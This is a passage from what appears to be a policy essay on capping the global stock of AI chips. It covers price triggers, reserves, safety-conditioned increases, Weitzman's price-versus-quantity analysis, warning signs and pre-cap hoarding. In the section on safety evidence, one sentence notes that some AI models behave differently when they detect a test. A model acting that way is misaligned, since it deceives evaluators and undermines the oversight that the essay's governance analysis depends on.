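The trigger also needs a reliable price. In the autumn of 2026, completed deals and advertised rates for the H100 were so far apart that a trigger at $3 an hour would have released chips under one measure and not the other. Large companies could push up an index based on few deals by renting to each other at high prices, and those that already owned plenty of chips would prefer to keep it below the trigger. The cap may also not be the cause of a high price. During the shortage of early 2026, a higher cap would have produced no extra chips.

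### Withdrawing allowance that nobody needs

The European Union's Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019, corrects the EU's carbon cap according to how many spare allowances companies have saved, rather than the price. If the total exceeds 833 million, governments auction fewer allowances over the next year and put the difference, normally 24% of the total, in the reserve. If it falls below 400 million, officials release 100 million from the reserve. At the start of 2023, the EU canceled most of what the reserve held, about 2.5 billion allowances, which is nearly two years of the emissions the market covers. Prices rose from under €10 a tonne in early 2018 to about €25 by the middle of 2019, and one of the main reasons was probably that traders knew the reserve was coming.

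Owners can't save chip time for a later year, but the parties could count unused allowance, meaning chips an owner may hold but hasn't bought. In the case where the cap grows by a factor of 1.5 a year and need by only 1.3, canceling 24% of the unused allowance each year would leave the cap at 218 million after three years instead of 338 million. That is still twice the need, so a chip reserve would have to remove allowance faster than the European one does.

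This correction causes little loss because it withdraws permission to buy chips that don't exist yet. But owners would anticipate it, and some would buy chips they didn't need to keep their allowance. A charge on every chip held would discourage this.

### Increases that depend on safety evidence

The rules discussed so far change the cap according to the date or demand. Supporters of a cap might prefer to raise it only when there is reason to think a bigger stock is safe. The AI Diffusion Rule included a limited version of this approach, which let the agency double a country's allowance if its government gave satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips. Those assurances concerned theft and diversion, which are easier to define than the safety of an AI model.

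The parties could likewise make increases depend on how well their inspections work. They might, for example, secretly plant undeclared workloads in monitored data centers and raise the cap only if inspectors found nearly all of them. This condition seems sensible because, in Gan's model, cheaper monitoring lets an agreement survive with a much larger stock. Evidence about the AI models themselves would be more relevant to some dangers but easier to game, because developers can prepare a model for known tests and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

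Governments would also judge the evidence with their own interests in mind. A government short of chips would tend to accept evidence for an increase, while one that wanted to hold back a rival could keep asking for more studies. If any party can veto an increase, a conditional cap may turn into a fixed cap. The Montreal Protocol partly addresses this problem by letting its parties tighten or relax agreed limits on ozone-depleting chemicals by a two-thirds vote, without new ratifications, after expert assessments at least every four years. Four years would be far too long for chips, because a requirement that grows 2.5-fold each year grows 39-fold in that time.

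OpenAI suggested a more direct limit in 2023, when OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of a collective agreement to hold the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made a similar suggestion about the computing used to create new models. Neither gave a rate. Computing is much easier to measure than capability, but it is an incomplete substitute because better methods get more out of each chip. If capability depended on the stock multiplied by its efficiency, the rule for chips would be

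allowed growth in stock = allowed growth in effective computing / growth in efficiency

With efficiency tripling each year, a limit that allowed effective computing to grow fourfold a year would let the chip stock grow by about a third annually, while a twofold limit would require the stock to shrink by a third. A capability limit could therefore require destroying chips even while demand for inference was rising.

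The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes an essay by the chief scientist, Pachocki, and measurements that OpenAI published with it. Before June 2026, OpenAI's coding agents together ran for less time than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday. A safety condition could use measurements like this, which OpenAI thinks companies should eventually have to publish. But the ratio rose from below one to about three within a few months, so parties that checked only once a year could easily miss such a change.

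### Prices, quantities and harm that jumps

Economists have long asked whether a cap should give way when demand is high. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman compared a fixed limit with a fixed charge when the regulator doesn't know what demand will be. A limit makes the quantity certain but leaves the price uncertain, and a charge does the reverse.

For chips, the charge would be an annual fee on each H100e. Let *b* be the rate at which the value of one more chip to users falls as the stock grows, and *h* the rate at which the harm from one more chip rises. If uncertainty about the value of a chip has variance *σ*², the fee's expected advantage over a cap is

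*σ*² × (*b* − *h*) / (2*b*²)

The fee is better when *b* is larger than *h*, because a shortage then hurts users a lot while some extra chips add little harm. The cap is better when *h* is larger.

Suppose the stock is 100 million H100e, each chip costs $10,000 a year and the elasticity is 0.5. Each extra million chips then lowers the value of the next chip by about $200 a year. If the expected harm from one more chip rose steadily from zero to $110,000 a year over the next 100 million, *h* would be $1,100 per million, and the cap would be clearly better. If it rose to only $11,000, *h* would be $110 per million, and the fee would be better. The parties have no good way to tell which case is closer to the truth.

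Weitzman's argument leads to a clearer answer if harm jumps at a known level. Suppose a stock of 150 million chips is safe and a slightly larger one isn't, and the parties set a fee that they expect to produce a stock of 100 million. If demand turns out twice as high as expected, the stock passes 150 million. A cap of 150 million prevents that, however high demand goes. Below 150 million, more chips do little extra harm, so the cap can follow demand. Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed in 1976 that combining a limit with prices generally does better than either alone. For chips with a known danger level, such a combination would be a cap that responds to demand but can't rise above a fixed ceiling.

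But nobody knows the danger level. Suppose it is equally likely to fall within any doubling of the stock between 11 million and 1.1 billion H100e, the range of the three illustrative safety ceilings. Each doubling then has a 15% chance of crossing it, whether from 50 to 100 million or from 100 to 200 million. Because the second doubling adds twice as many chips, each of its chips adds half as much risk. With the danger level this uncertain, expected harm no longer has the steep rise that favored a cap. This isn't a reason to let the stock grow, because Weitzman's formula compares a fee and a cap that are each set as well as possible, and someone who rejects a 15% risk would stop the growth with either.

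A second reason for caution about caps that rise with demand is that the harm from AI may well tend to be high at the same times as the cost of restraint. Robert Stavins pointed out in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (1996) that a fixed quantity does better under those conditions. If demand for chips surges because models have become much more capable, those models may also be more dangerous, and a price trigger would then release the most chips when they could do the most harm.

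Richard Newell and William Pizer extended Weitzman's comparison to indexed limits in *Indexed Regulation* (2008). They asked when a limit proportional to some index beats a fixed one. The answer depends on how much the index varies, how much the ideal quantity varies, and how closely the two move together. An index helps if roughly

(variation of the index / variation of the ideal quantity) / correlation < 2

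where variation means the standard deviation as a share of the average. For carbon dioxide, they found that tying emissions to economic output would beat a fixed limit for about half of the 19 largest emitters, including the United States and China, although a price would do better still for all 19.

If token counts varied 1.5 times as much as the ideal chip stock, with a correlation of 0.7, the left side of the formula would be 2.1, and a proportional token index would do slightly worse than a fixed cap. An index based on chips in use would probably do better, if inspectors could measure them honestly. Near a known danger level, however, the ideal stock hardly changes with demand, so the left side becomes very large and even an accurate index of demand does worse than a fixed cap.

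Quantity limits are more attractive for chips than for carbon dioxide. Most of the harm from carbon dioxide comes from the total built up over many decades, so a single year's excess matters little, and Newell and Pizer argued in 2003 that this favors prices over quantity limits. In late 2026, by contrast, more than half of all AI computing power was less than a year old. One year's mistake could therefore double the stock, and its owners could use all of it at once.

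### Signs that the cap is wrong

The parties will need to notice a wrong cap before it does much damage. If they let owners trade allowances, the price of an allowance would be the best single sign of a tight cap, because it directly measures the cap's shadow price. High rents for chip time are a less clear sign, because a shortage of factories or power could also cause them. Every sign has some other possible cause, so the parties would have to consider several together.

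| Sign | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances trade at a high and rising price | Cap too low | A few companies are hoarding allowances |
| Rents rise far above the cost of new chips | Cap too low | Factories or power supplies can't keep up |
| Small customers pay a growing premium | Cap too low | Large buyers have signed long contracts |
| Owners leave much of their allowance unused | Cap too high | New data centers are late |
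| Rents fall toward the cost of running the chips | Cap too high | Better chips have made old ones less attractive |
| More chip time goes to work with no outside customer | Cap too high, or restricted work | Companies are using more agents themselves |

The last row may matter most for safety. An agreement could set a cap that closely matches the required stock and still fail if developers were gradually moving chips from serving customers to research.

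Reviews have to be frequent because, at 2.5-fold annual growth, the required stock rises by about 26% between quarterly reviews and more than doubles between annual ones. The quarterly steps in the AI Diffusion Rule were about the right length, but the agency had fixed their size in advance. A treaty could set a small quarterly increase by default and let a review raise or lower it within narrow limits. The parties should also decide in advance what happens if a review ends without agreement. A deadlock would hurt users if the default were no increase, but defaulting to the scheduled increase would give a party that wants more chips little reason to settle.

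### Why raising a cap is easier than lowering it

The parties can correct a cap that is too low by permitting more chips, but if the cap is too high and owners have already installed the chips, somebody has to give up working equipment. The running example's first 50 million H100e of growth represents $1.65 trillion of investment, at about $33,000 each. Even buying those chips back at half price would cost over $800 billion. The parties could instead stop all production and wait for owners to retire old chips. If owners retired a fifth of their chips each year, a stock of 200 million would take about three years to fall to 100 million. Each country would also have an incentive to delay its own retirements until it had seen its rival's.

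This difference favors starting low and raising the cap as evidence comes in. But raising the cap doesn't immediately produce chips. An advanced chip takes several months to make, package and put into a server, and installation may take another quarter. A new factory takes years, which matters if a tight cap has already shrunk the industry. At a stock of 100 million H100e with a fifth retired each year, factories would need to make only 20 million a year, all of them replacements, compared with roughly 33 million in 2026. If the parties then doubled the cap, the stock could at first grow only as fast as owners postponed retirements or chipmakers got more H100e from the same factories.

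The parties could shorten the delay by paying for idle factory capacity or keeping sealed chips in monitored warehouses. Sealed chips would be faster, since owners could have them running within weeks if the power and buildings were ready. But a government that left the agreement could also put them to use quickly, so factory capacity is the safer reserve, though slower.

### Hoarding before the cap starts

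Buyers who expect a cap will try to buy chips before it takes effect. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how Huawei did this with high-bandwidth memory, which it needs for its AI chips. News of likely US restrictions on memory exports to China came out about six months before the restrictions, and Huawei used the time to build a stockpile.

Even without hoarding, growth during a long notice period would use up the headroom. If the parties announced a cap of 100 million chips when the stock was 50 million, and the stock kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would reach 79 million after six months and 125 million after a year. With a year's notice, the cap would be too low on its first day, and the parties would probably raise it rather than order the destruction of 25 million chips. The incentive to buy early is even greater if national shares depend on existing stocks. With a headroom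 of 2, each chip a country added before the count would entitle it to two chips under the cap.

The parties could calculate the shares as of a date before the negotiations became public. Chips bought after that date would still count toward each country's cap but wouldn't raise its allowance. The AI Diffusion Rule did something similar by counting exports from January 2025, although companies had until May to comply with most of it. Companies could also hoard parts if a chip counts only once it leaves the packaging plant. They could stockpile bare silicon and memory without limit and have them packaged as soon as the agreement weakens, so the parties would need declarations of those stocks as well.
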